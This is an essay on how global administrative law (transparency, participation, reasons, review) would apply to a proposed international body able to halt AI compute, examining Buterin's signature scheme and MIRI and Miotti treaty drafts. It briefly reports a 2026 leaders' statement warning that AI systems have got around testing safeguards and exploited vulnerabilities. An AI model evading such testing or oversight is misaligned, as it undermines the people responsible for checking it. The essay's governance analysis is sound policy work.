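# Global administrative law and the power to halt AI compute

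## What global administrative law asks of international bodies

Global administrative law is a set of procedural rules and principles for bodies that regulate across borders. Its main principles are that a body should be transparent about how it decides, let those it affects participate, give reasons for its decisions, and submit them to review by someone independent who can correct them. The name dates from the early 2000s, when scholars around New York University School of Law began collecting examples from fields such as bank supervision, refugee status and doping in sport. The idea is older. In the nineteenth century, international unions coordinated postal services and telecommunications, and jurists such as Lorenz von Stein wrote about a corresponding international administrative law. The subject mostly dropped out of the textbooks after 1945.

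Global administrative law matters for AI because several proposals would give an international body the power to stop or restrict compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI systems. No such "halt body" exists yet. If states created one, a single order could shut down a firm's main business, and the body might have to issue that order within hours. Most administrative procedure was developed for slower decisions, so how much of it would work for a halt body is an open question.

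### Governance as administration

In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, the field's founding statement, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argued that much of global governance is administration of a kind any national public lawyer would recognise. They defined this administration as whatever is neither treaty-making nor the settlement of disputes between two parties. It includes writing standards, certifying projects, grading countries and putting names on sanctions lists. National ministries once made many of these decisions, and parliaments and courts could check them. At the global level those checks are weaker or missing, which leaves what they call an "accountability deficit".

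Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) saw two responses. National courts and legislatures were starting to scrutinise international decisions, and some global bodies were adopting their own procedures, often after public criticism. They inferred an emerging body of law from these scattered practices and defined it broadly, to include any mechanism, principle or practice that affects the accountability of global administrators. Their descriptive claim was modest. They called the field "embryonic", and six years later Kingsbury and Donaldson (2011), in *Global Administrative Law*, still found only broad and uneven trends towards the four principles.

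Kingsbury and colleagues sort global administration into five types, which overlap in practice. The last column below applies their scheme to AI, which they did not discuss.

| Type | Example | A halt that would fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Formal international organisation | The UN Security Council and its sanctions committees | A treaty body orders the halt |
| Network of national regulators | The Basel Committee, where central bankers coordinate bank rules without a treaty | AI regulators agree informally to halt together |
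| Distributed administration, in which national regulators decide matters of global concern | National environmental agencies that carry out climate agreements | A national regulator carries out a treaty body's order, or stops hardware abroad on its own authority |
| Hybrid of governments and private actors | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food-safety standards | States and chipmakers run the halt body jointly |
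| Private body with regulatory functions | The International Organization for Standardization | An industry consortium switches off its members' hardware |

A halt body would probably fit both the first and third rows, because a treaty organisation would need national regulators to reach the data centres. Kingsbury (2020), in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, describes an existing arrangement of this kind. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, in effect requires every country, member or not, to run a financial intelligence unit, then sends assessors and publishes their findings. A halt treaty could require a compute regulator in each country on the same pattern.

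That arrangement splits responsibility. Kingsbury points out that often one body takes a decision, many others carry it out, and a third hears challenges from people who had no part in the first two steps. A national regulator that cuts off a firm might tell it that the real decision was made elsewhere, and the halt body might answer that it had never dealt with the firm. Kingsbury also notes that in extreme cases the local administrators are richer and politically stronger than the global institution they serve, and come to dominate it. If most of the covered hardware sits in a few countries, the regulators of those countries would be well placed to dominate the halt body.

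A national regulator that acts alone can also be held to these standards. In the Shrimp–Turtle case of 1998, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) objected that the United States had restricted shrimp imports without giving the exporting countries a formal opportunity to be heard or to answer the arguments against them. That duty came from trade agreements the United States had signed, so a regulator that disabled chips abroad would owe foreigners a similar hearing only if some agreement or its own law covered the act. A state can also enforce a global norm without anyone having appointed it to do so. Kingsbury and Donaldson describe how the US State Department grades almost every country each year on human trafficking, by standards that broadly follow a UN protocol. Poor grades can bring American sanctions. The protocol does not specifically authorise this, and the department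 also grades countries that never joined it.

### The four principles

Transparency means access to a body's decisions and to the documents and information behind them. The parties to a decision need a narrow form of transparency in order to take part, and the public is owed a wider form. Kingsbury and colleagues treat transparency as a foundation for the other principles and as a check in its own right, since officials whose documents are open face scrutiny from the public and their peers.

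Participation gives affected parties a chance to put their views and information before the decision-maker, but not a vote or a veto. An affected party here is any state, firm or user whose rights or interests a halt affects, whether or not the order names it. Participation consists of notice and a hearing. To give notice, the body tells the party what it proposes to do or has done, and on what grounds, early enough for a useful answer. A hearing lets the party give that answer, in writing or in person, to someone who has to consider it.

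Reason-giving requires the body to state the grounds of its decision, not just the power it relies on, and to respond to the main arguments made to it. Kingsbury and Donaldson cite *Djibouti v France* (2008), in which the International Court of Justice interpreted a treaty that obliged each side to give reasons when it refused the other legal assistance. The treaty allowed refusal where a state's essential interests were at stake, but the Court held that the refusing state had to give substantive grounds and could not merely point to that clause. A halt order justified only by "international security" would have the same defect under a similar treaty duty.

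Review means that someone independent of those who made a decision examines it and can correct it or recommend a correction. Its forms vary widely. The Court of Arbitration for Sport hears athletes' appeals in doping cases. The World Bank Inspection Panel investigates complaints that the Bank has broken its own policies, and it can report its findings and make recommendations but cannot stop a project.

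The principles depend on one another. A hearing is close to useless if the affected party hasn't been told the grounds for the decision, and a reviewer has little to test if no reasons were given. Even well-drafted rules leave some practical difficulties. Kingsbury and Donaldson observe that collective bodies find it hard to agree on coherent reasons, and that reviewers find it hard to tell whether the reasons given were the real ones. A council of states voting on a halt would face both problems, since its members might vote the same way for quite different reasons.

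Global administrative law deals mainly with procedure, but Kingsbury and colleagues also list some substantive standards. One is proportionality, which requires that a measure not do more harm than its aim justifies. They found it well established in European human rights law and in trade law, but barely applied in many other areas of global administration.

### General rules and individual decisions

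How much procedure an international body owes depends heavily on whether it is making a general rule or an individual decision. A general rule applies to everyone who meets its terms, now or later, while an individual decision settles the position of a particular party. Many national systems treat rule-making as a kind of legislation and leave it outside administrative law. Kingsbury and Donaldson include it in global administrative law because international bodies now make so many subsidiary rules, and because the United States and other countries have long governed such rules through administrative procedure.

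The usual procedure for making a rule is notice and comment. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet addresses, must follow the full procedure under its bylaws when a policy would substantially affect the internet or third parties. It must publish the proposal, allow a reasonable time for comment, and let people see and reply to one another's comments, but nobody gets a personal hearing. However, in 2005 Kingsbury and colleagues found participation rights in global rule-making in only a limited number of areas, and no general practice of giving reasons for rules.

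Individual decisions require more procedural safeguards. The same authors write that when an administrator infringes someone's rights, the person is generally entitled to a hearing beforehand, reasons specific to the case, and the possibility of independent review. The anti-doping system comes close to this standard, since an athlete can be heard, receives a written decision with reasons, and can appeal.

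A standing rule that no one may train a model above a certain size without permission is rule-making, and notice and comment would suit it. A targeted halt, such as an order to a named firm to shut down a named data centre, is an individual decision and attracts the fuller set of protections, at least in principle. A general halt, which stops all covered hardware or all covered training at once, is harder to classify. It has the form of a rule, but a rule usually governs future conduct and leaves time for comment. A general halt takes effect immediately, and if only a handful of firms do the kind of training it covers, the body knows exactly whom it is stopping. Kingsbury and Donaldson define an individual decision by its effect on identifiable actors or interests. On that test, a general halt with few addressees looks much more like a bundle of individual decisions, and a body should not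 be able to avoid hearings by leaving the names out.

### What the procedure is for

Kingsbury and colleagues distinguish three purposes that such procedure can serve, and each would produce a rather different halt body.

The least demanding aim is accountability within the regime, where procedure helps the centre of an institution control its outlying parts. For example, the World Bank's Board can use the Inspection Panel to find out whether managers follow the Bank's policies. In a halt body, the centre would be the member states, which would want to know whether the secretariat had kept to its mandate and whether national regulators had actually switched the machines off. This requires clear limits on powers, a record of each decision and regular reports to members, but it does not obviously require giving the firms a hearing.

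Protecting rights requires more, because the party affected by a decision can demand a hearing, reasons and review in its own right. These rights may belong to individuals or firms. The argument also extends to states, which have an interest in keeping an international body within its powers, and to third parties. A hospital that runs its software in a halted data centre would be a third party, though how far its claim should reach is debatable.

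The third purpose is democracy. There is no world parliament whose statutes a global administrator could follow, and the paper finds no convincing theory of what should stand in for one. It suggests setting the question of democracy aside for the time being and pursuing the two more limited aims. For a halt body, any democratic input would have to come mostly when the general rules are written, because governments and publics can't debate what should trigger a halt during an emergency.

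The paper also links these purposes to different kinds of international order. It describes arms control as traditionally "pluralist", meaning that states cooperate only where they agree and usually keep implementation in their own hands. It argues that in such an order, procedure based on accountability to member states or on the rights of states can take hold, while procedure based on individual rights has little social support. A halt body would resemble arms control more than sport or food safety, so firms' claims to a hearing might be the hardest to establish, even though firms operate much of the hardware. The classification could change. The paper noted that private contractors were already eroding the view of security as a matter between governments, and private ownership of data centres also weakens that view.

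### Weaker procedure in security matters

National law commonly relaxes administrative procedure for national security and for central banks. Kingsbury and colleagues say that how far, if at all, global bodies should copy these exceptions needs careful thought, and their evidence from the Security Council shows how far the relaxation can go. When the Council imposed economic sanctions on a state, people who lived or did business there had no way to be heard beforehand. Individuals whose assets the Council had frozen under its anti-terrorism resolutions could challenge the listing afterwards, but only if a government took up their case. No independent body scrutinised the Council's sanctions decisions. Kingsbury and colleagues concluded that the Council had accepted minimal standards of participation, reason-giving and review, and had not been able to dismiss demands for more. It later created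 an ombudsperson for some sanctions cases.

The 2005 article also discusses speed, but in the context of diplomacy. It considers how strictly national law should treat officials who take part in global decision-making. The need for confidentiality, flexibility and speed in international negotiations may justify lighter procedure. The article gives equal weight to the opposite argument, that procedure should perhaps be stricter because global decisions are more opaque than national ones and no parliament oversees them. Since the discussion concerns the speed diplomats need to close a deal, it tells us rather little about an order that has to be issued the same night.

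Kingsbury accepts that these procedures take money and time, and that in security matters transparency may defeat the purpose of the regulation. A developer with early warning of a halt could move or hide its work. But he also sees a greater need for procedure where a regime has to prevent free riding or may impose serious deprivations on people, and a halt would plausibly do both. The case for secrecy and the case for safeguards are therefore both stronger for a halt, and calling it a security measure does not settle which should prevail. Some of the conflict is about timing, because the danger of a tip-off is a good reason to delay notice until the order has taken effect but a much weaker reason to refuse review a week later.

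### Whether it is law

A sceptic could accept the four principles as good practice for institutions but deny that they have legal force. The usual sources of international law support them only in part. Treaties rarely deal with administrative procedure, Kingsbury and colleagues write, and those that do mostly bind states rather than international institutions. Custom is based on what states do, so the practice of other bodies does not fully count. General principles of law require more agreement among legal systems than global administration has shown so far.

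Scholars have proposed other foundations for global administrative law. One is a revived *ius gentium*, a law of peoples that would draw norms from the practice of many kinds of actor, much as merchants' customs once produced commercial law, but nobody has settled whose practice counts. Another treats every exercise of international public authority as subject to general principles of public law. This approach works best where states have delegated the power. A third is national law, which has already had practical effects. Kingsbury and Donaldson cite the *Kadi* litigation, in which the European courts found that the European Union had breached fundamental rights when it carried out Security Council asset freezes under a very summary listing procedure. The Council's committee later changed its procedure.

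Kingsbury's 2020 paper discusses several philosophical doubts about global administrative law. Alexander Somek had argued that its practices do not bind anyone, and that one could describe them just as plausibly as "mere instances of permissible conduct". Liam Murphy asked what the word "law" adds. His own answer was that law is the kind of order whose rules it would be right to enforce, where enforcement is feasible. He argued that people worried about unaccountable institutions want exactly this, and would not be content with "international organization ethics". Murphy also objected to building the law up sector by sector, because the fragments might weaken respect for law everywhere.

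In reply, Kingsbury first separates a body's founding rules, its output and the procedure by which it reaches that output. The procedure can be law even if the output is not. On this view, a halt body that could only recommend a halt might still have a legal duty to hear the parties first. He then argues that where no state or other strong authority fixes what counts as law, the participants in a practice can decide that for themselves, and can include a requirement of "publicness". This means that law must take account of the whole public it concerns and be addressed to that public. Some sympathetic readers think this goes further than legal positivism allows. Kingsbury wants to keep that theory, which holds that what counts as law does not depend on its merits. Paul Craig accepts that global administrative law is law, but only if one gives up positivism. Kingsbury doubts that theory can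 settle the matter, since the claims are partly about what institutions will do.

Other critics are less concerned with the label than with what the procedure legitimises. Kingsbury and Donaldson cite Carol Harlow, among others, for the complaint that a focus on process accepts existing inequalities of power and offers only small reforms. *Taming Governance with Legality?* (Kuo 2011) argues that global administrative law has begun to function as a constitution without any people having made one. Its defenders appeal to publicness to fill the gap, but Kuo says the publics they have in mind are "informed but privileged players", each attached to a particular regulatory regime. He calls the result the "privatization of legitimacy". On his account, good reasons make a decision more rational but do not supply the authority to impose it. Nico Krisch, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has raised a related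 difficulty. Kuo cites him on the problems that pluralism creates for global administrative law and on the contest between constituencies in global governance. In the case of a halt, a country whose industry depends on the data centres and a country that fears what runs in them would each claim to be the public that matters.

Kingsbury answers these objections pragmatically. Procedure can bring in interests that a body would otherwise disregard, and he does not think it displaces a more promising strategy. He concedes that it may also prove to be window-dressing, depending on struggles fought case by case. This is a reasonable defence of having the procedures, but it does not really answer Kuo, who could accept all of it and still deny that the body has authority to act. However, Kuo's objection is strongest against networks, private bodies and hybrids, whose power was never clearly granted.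 A body set up to halt AI compute under a treaty ratified by national parliaments would at least have the ordinary authority of state consent, though people may disagree about how much authority that confers.

The legal status of the principles also matters less in practice than the theory might suggest, because global bodies usually need someone else's cooperation. Kingsbury describes how courts, national agencies and other international bodies, when deciding whether to recognise a global decision, often consider whether the body was transparent, heard the parties, gave reasons and allowed review. *Kadi* is an example. A halt body that relied on national regulators would face the same test each time a regulator, or a judge in the regulator's country, decided whether to comply. This pressure works slowly, and the political conditions behind it have worsened. By about 2015, in Kingsbury's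 account, hardly any national politician would champion "global governance", and some of the forces that had spread these procedures since 1990 had weakened. States that wanted a halt body to follow these procedures would do better to write them into its treaty than to wait for them to develop.

### A proposal for a global AI agency

*A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI*, by the administrative law professor José Ignacio Hernández in The Regulatory Review, applies the field directly to AI. It starts from a call by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI, and sets out three steps towards it. Scholars and policymakers would first compare national systems and identify the administrative-law principles they share, including transparency, reason-giving, due process and proportionality. Governments and civil society would then cooperate through non-binding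 instruments and public-private networks. The last step, which Hernández calls the hardest, is a global agency with power to make rules and decide individual cases.

The order is sensible, and the first step addresses the weakness of general principles as a source of law, since a careful comparison might show more agreement than anyone has yet demonstrated. The obstacle he identifies is that global structures still depend on treaties, and therefore on the capacity of individual governments, which is weakest in parts of the Global South. His agency would have both powers needed for a halt. But he does not discuss emergencies, so he leaves open what due process would mean if the agency had to stop a training run before hearing from the firm.

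## What a halt body would decide

The published proposals for a halt body differ in what it would decide, and so in its procedural duties. In one, three international bodies would decide each week whether all the world's large AI hardware may keep running. In another, an agency would examine individual training runs and could pause any of them. A third would leave halting to national governments. A negotiated treaty would probably change many of these details.

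### Weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain who is generally wary of central control, wrote in *d/acc* about what regulation he would support if AI risk was high and superintelligence might be only about five years away. His first choice was legal liability for the harm that AI causes. If that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available compute by roughly 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare.

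Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that any machine can check. The signatures would not refer to any particular device, so the same three would keep every covered machine worldwide running. The hardware could also require proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain, which would stop them from secretly giving one to a favoured customer.

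Buterin wants this uniformity mainly because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government that writes safety rules to exempt its own military. A shutdown that relied on legal orders would tend to accumulate such exemptions, whereas hardware that accepts only a universal signature makes them hard to grant.

The hardware would run only if all three bodies signed, so any one of them could halt it by refusing, whereas a veto in the UN Security Council prevents action. Restarting the hardware would require all three to sign.

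The scheme could also take days to stop the hardware. If the bodies signed on Monday and saw alarming test results on Tuesday, the hardware would still run until the following Monday. To stop it within hours, they would need a much shorter cycle or a separate stop command, and Buterin proposes neither. He does not name the three bodies, and his only guidance on when they should stop signing is a reference to warning signs that a nearly superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophe. He calls the idea a stopgap because he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer does now.

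### The draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, has set out a much more elaborate system. One version is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and they call many of their numbers guesses.

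The proposed treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All member states would sit in a Conference, which would set overall policy and the budget. A 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, would make most of the important decisions. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work. Each Executive Council member would have one vote, most decisions would need a simple majority, and the permanent members would have no veto.

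The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, it uses. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. States would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency before it started, while smaller runs would need no approval. Owners could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At the speed the draft gives for an H100, 16 of them running at full capacity would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

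A state that reports a run must provide the training code and an estimate of the run's size, and give the agency supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can prevent this by announcing that it needs more time. The draft does not limit the number of extensions, but a state may appeal against excessive delay.

The agency could also stop work that had already begun. If monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could pause one training run or a whole class of runs until it judged that continuing was safe. A state that discovered a run over the limit would have to stop it without waiting for an order, and the run could resume only with the agency's approval. The draft gives the pause power to the agency as a whole and does not specify which organ would use it. This gap is serious because the Director-General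 could issue an order in minutes, while the Council could not vote until ten of its members had assembled.

Another version of MIRI's draft is built around a coalition led by the United States and China. At first those two states would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical staff. A run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. This version drops the 30-day rule, so a developer whose request went unanswered would have to wait, whereas the other version would let it start.

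*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives an international agency much less to do. States themselves would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Each would have to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crossed the upper limit, or for cutting off access to a dangerous model. The treaty would commit states only to negotiate about an agency. If they created one, it would adjust the limits, and it could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

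Both drafts use the figure of 10²⁴, but they count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while the If Anyone Builds It draft counts either 16-bit equivalents or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. A firm accused of crossing the limit could therefore reasonably dispute the agency's count, and would need to see how it was made. Miotti's ban also covers possessing and using systems above the limit, so it would affect a hospital that relied on a large existing model. The training limits in the other draft would leave that model running.

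A body could also act earlier, on the supply of chips. Both versions of MIRI's draft would stop AI chip production at any factory where inspectors could not track the output, and the coalition version would also allow an annual production cap. A production limit does not restrict existing data centres, and it takes effect over months or years. The body would usually have time to publish a proposal and hear objections before imposing one, which makes it a much easier case for administrative law than an overnight halt.

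### Five kinds of decision

Across these proposals, a halt body might make five kinds of decisions: setting thresholds, ordering a general halt, ordering a targeted halt, refusing or delaying permission for new work, and allowing halted work to resume.

| Decision | Buterin | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | No training limit, only a line between industrial and consumer hardware | Secretariat proposes and Council approves; the Director-General can act alone for 30 days | States review the limit every year; a future agency would adjust it |
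| General halt | Any one of three bodies withholds its signature | The agency pauses a class of training runs | The treaty bans all systems above the limit |
| Targeted halt | Impossible by design | The agency pauses a named run | The state concerned stops the run |
| Refusing or delaying permission | Only for all hardware together | The agency refuses, or extends its 30-day deadline | National regulators decide, below the ban |
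| Allowing work to resume | All three bodies sign again | The agency deems the work safe | A future agency may lift the ban |

Setting a new threshold can stop work at once, even though it looks like ordinary rule-making. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the Director-General may change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. If she lowered the main limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³, every training run between the two figures would immediately become unlawful without a halt order. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Ten of the Council's 15 members make a quorum and a majority of those voting decides, so as few as six members could keep the change in force, or fewer if some abstained.

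A limit that applies only to future runs can wait for notice and comment, but one that interrupts current runs is in effect a general halt and should carry the same protections. A body could exempt runs already under way, but in an emergency those may be the runs it needs to stop.

Thresholds also go out of date, which makes slow rule-making a problem. Buterin gives the example of SB-1047, a California bill aimed mainly at models that cost more than $100 million to train. He notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, soon reported a leading model that cost only $6 million, and that developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. A halt body with a compute threshold might likewise have to revise it often. It could reasonably use a shorter comment period for small technical corrections than for a change that made the rule apply to a new group of developers.

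A general halt rests mostly on a judgement about the state of the technology. The body has to decide whether the danger is common to all the work it wants to stop, and whether a narrower order would be enough. A firm's good record may not matter to that judgement, because the body might need to stop careful developers too if it could not tell in time which systems were dangerous.

To order a targeted halt, the body needs facts about one place or project, such as who controls the hardware, what is running on it and how large the run is. The operator usually knows this best, so a hearing does more to prevent mistakes in a targeted halt than in a general one. Yet the If Anyone Builds It draft would let the agency act on little evidence. AI hardware must be shut down wherever the agency considers its verification methods inadequate, even without any sign of a violation. The draft also presumes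 that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so the agency would not have to prove intent. These rules may be justified if a single mistake could be fatal, but an operator would then need to know what evidence would satisfy the agency.

The same draft would let an individual state with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence halt it by force as a last resort. The state could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack the site, and the Council would examine the action afterwards. A government, rather than the agency, would thus first decide on the most drastic kind of targeted halt, and that government might also be the target's commercial or military rival.

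Refusing permission for a run is usually less urgent than halting one, because the work has not started. Delay may cost the developer a great deal of money, but the agency can hear the developer before deciding without letting a dangerous run continue. The main risk is that the agency never issues a decision. It could block a project for years by repeatedly extending its deadline, without saying what was wrong with the project. States, not firms, report runs to the agency and hold the right to appeal against delay, so a developer whose government did not want to argue its case might have no way to appeal.

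Drafters of emergency powers can easily neglect the decision about resuming work, but it determines how long the damage lasts. By then the hardware is off, so the argument for acting without a hearing is much weaker. The main difficulty is deciding who must prove what. If the developer must show that its system is safe, it may need compute to run the tests, and the halt has taken that compute away. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but these need a two-thirds vote of the Council, while most other decisions need only a majority. If the Council ordered the halt, an exception could therefore be harder to obtain than the halt itself.

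### When silence is a halt

Under Buterin's scheme, the hardware stops at the end of the week if any one of the three bodies does not sign, whether that body has decided on a halt or failed to do its job. Usually, if an authority does nothing, people can carry on as before.

Requiring all three bodies to sign every week might make accidental halts more common than one would expect. Suppose that each body missed one signature in a thousand because of a cyberattack, a lost key or a budget dispute, and that these failures were independent. The three bodies would have to provide 156 signatures over 52 weeks, and the chance of receiving every one would be 0.999 to the power of 156, or about 86%. That leaves roughly a one-in-seven chance of at least one accidental halt each year. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would fall to about one in 6,400, but a deliberate halt would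 then need two bodies to refuse. The failure rate is only an assumption, and a common cause such as a war could disable two bodies at once.

The length of the cycle creates a similar trade-off. If the hardware needed a new signature every six hours, the bodies could halt it within six hours, but their staff would have at most six hours to repair a technical fault before data centres started to shut down. Monthly signatures would give them plenty of time for repairs but make the scheme almost useless in an emergency. A separate stop command would allow a faster halt without a short cycle, and sending it would require a recorded decision. However, an operator could evade the command by disconnecting its hardware from the network. Expiring signatures are harder to evade because disconnected hardware would still stop when its signature expired.

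A halt by silence is a bigger problem for administrative law because it may leave nothing to examine. A formal refusal has a date, a vote and perhaps a statement of reasons. If a meeting never takes place, nobody can say with confidence who, if anyone, decided to stop the hardware. A government with influence over one of the three bodies could exploit this by keeping its officials away from meetings until other states made a concession.

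A body with this kind of power would therefore need to account for its inaction as well as its decisions. It could be required to vote on every renewal, so that every missing signature was either a recorded refusal or an admitted failure. A refusal would have to meet the requirements for a general halt, while a failure would call for immediate repair. The treaty might let the other two bodies keep the hardware running for a few days after an admitted failure, although an attacker who wanted to prevent a real halt could then try to make a refusal look like a fault. Neither solution is perfect, but it seems wrong to let a body stop most of the world's AI hardware without saying whether it meant to.

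MIRI's two versions differ on what happens when the agency does not respond to a proposed training run. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the developer may eventually proceed, so an overworked secretariat might let a dangerous run begin because nobody had read the file. The coalition version makes the developer wait, which means an absent inspector can hold up harmless research. This second default is easier to defend for new work, since a run that has not started can usually wait. The rule that hardware must be switched off when verification is inadequate is harder to defend, because the inadequacy may be the agency's own fault, and an agency that neglected its inspection methods could end up shutting down more firms. Operators should at least be able to ask whether a better method would allow them to continue.

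### The all-or-nothing problem

If the signature is universal, the three bodies cannot stop one firm without stopping all the others, so they can't use the power to punish a critic or protect a national champion. Many procedural rights exist to prevent this sort of abuse, and lawyers may undervalue a design that already provides some of the same protection. The governments behind the bodies also have a reason to be careful, because a halt would stop their own industrial AI hardware too.

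The drawback is that nobody can get an exemption, because the bodies could sign only for all the hardware in the world or for none of it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans and rents its compute from a large data centre. When the signatures stop, the hospital's software stops too, even if everyone agrees that it poses no danger. The bodies could give the hospital a fair hearing and accept every point it made, but they would still be unable to help it.

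Judges and other reviewers would be in the same position. If a firm showed after the halt that there was never any reason to stop its work, a reviewer could normally release that firm and leave the rest of the order in place. With a universal signature, the reviewer can restart the firm's hardware only by restarting everyone's, possibly including the system that caused the alarm. Few reviewers would do that for one appellant. The firm could still win its case and receive money or a public correction, but its hardware would stay halted.

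Three measures could soften the problem, but each has drawbacks. The hospital could move its software to hardware outside the scheme, but only a tenth to a hundredth of the previous compute would be available, and many other users would want it. Manufacturers could make hospital hardware that needed no signature, but someone would have to decide who qualified, and armed forces would be among the first to apply. Or the bodies could issue a separate signature for each device, which would allow exemptions and individual remedies. But separate signatures would also restore the power to single out a firm, and Buterin chose a universal signature because he thought exemptions would spread.

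The If Anyone Builds It draft lists medical technology and self-driving vehicles among the activities for which the Council may allow exceptions. This would allow individual hearings, but the Council would have to defend every decision to grant or refuse an exception, because a country whose request failed would want to know why another country's had succeeded.

The hospital's difficulty depends partly on what the halt stops, because hospitals mostly run finished models and seldom train large new ones. The same draft would let the agency restrict the connections between chips, or how fast they work, to distinguish permitted use of a model from prohibited training. If such methods worked reliably, a halt on training could spare most hospitals without a list of exemptions. They would not be enough if the danger came from a model that was already running, a case Buterin's scheme is also designed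 for.

Where a halt has to be universal, the people it would harm need to be heard well before it begins, ideally while states are deciding which hardware to cover and what should happen to essential services during a halt. Hospitals could then argue for reserve hardware or a compensation fund. A hearing after the halt could still bring out evidence that the whole measure was a mistake, and groups of users might do better to present that evidence together than to ask separately for exemptions that no one can grant.

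### What governments have asked for so far

Governments have been discussing something much weaker. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It warns that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Hindustan Times counted 22 leaders who had endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada and the European Commission, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The list did not include the United States or China, whose agreement a halt would need most.

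The statement urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, says the leaders urged "binding safety measures", and the statement does call for mandatory testing before companies release their models. But as Hindustan Times points out, the statement is not itself binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

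Of the five decisions, only setting thresholds has a near equivalent in the statement, in the form of standards. The power to convene states is not a power to halt anything, because each state would remain free to do nothing unless the states agreed on something further.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports on a memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". This could mean a halt body that issues orders, or an organisation that only helps governments agree on a slowdown.

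Even the institution in the leaders' statement could need some of the same procedures. Before it convened states, someone would have to find that a system had crossed a capability threshold, and the finding would probably concern one company's model. In response, national regulators might restrict the model and customers might leave. The company would have good reason to ask for the evidence and a chance to answer it, even though the institution itself had not halted anything.

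## Transparency: what the body must publish and what it may keep secret

A company facing a halt will want to see the case against it. The public mostly wants to know who can order a halt, on what grounds, and whether they followed their own rules. The halt body could publish its trigger criteria, its members' names and interests, their votes and dissents, the evidence, and the order. Much of the disagreement about transparency is about timing, because the body could publish the criteria years ahead, but announcing an order a day early might defeat it.

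The World Health Organization (WHO) is the closest working example. In 2005 its member states gave its Director-General the power to declare global health emergencies, and after some serious mistakes the organisation has since changed what it discloses. The comparison is limited because an AI developer, unlike a virus, would react to an announcement.

### How the WHO declares an emergency

During the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO staff advised travellers to avoid Toronto, Hong Kong and several Chinese provinces, although no rule clearly allowed them to. *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (Heath, 2016) describes how the response won wide praise and states then wrote a similar power into the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the international spread of disease.

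Under the Regulations, the Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the spread of disease, and be one that may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the state where the outbreak is happening. If the two have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General can declare the emergency over the state's objection. An Emergency Committee advises the Director-General, who picks its members from a standing list of experts. Every government can add one name to that list.

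The committee's views are published with the decision, so a Director-General who rejects them has to explain why in public. When Heath wrote, no Director-General had ever rejected them. The official review of the 2009 swine flu response helps to explain why. The committee met only when the Director-General asked it to, usually to discuss a proposal that WHO staff had already prepared, and a draft of her announcement circulated during the meeting. Members decided everything by consensus and apparently did not confer between meetings. Anyone who disagreed would have struggled to organise opposition, and outsiders would have seen only a unanimous result.

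A declaration can have large effects even though it does not oblige states to do anything. Britain, for example, had signed contracts for swine flu vaccine that took effect automatically once the WHO declared an emergency.

The WHO needs people to trust it because its powers are mostly advisory. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022), in *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers*, treat damage to its reputation as an important practical check on it, since legal immunity has blocked attempts to sue international organisations in national courts. They doubt that global administrative law helps much here, because states and international organisations have given it little recognition. A halt body that could switch off hardware remotely would depend less on trust than the WHO does, so it would have less reason to publish anything voluntarily. States would therefore need to write a duty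 to publish into its founding treaty.

### The anonymous committee of 2009

When H1N1 swine flu spread in 2009, the WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until the emergency was over. It later said that this protected their independence. SARS had shown how much economic and social disruption an emergency could cause, so companies or governments might lobby or pressure the experts.

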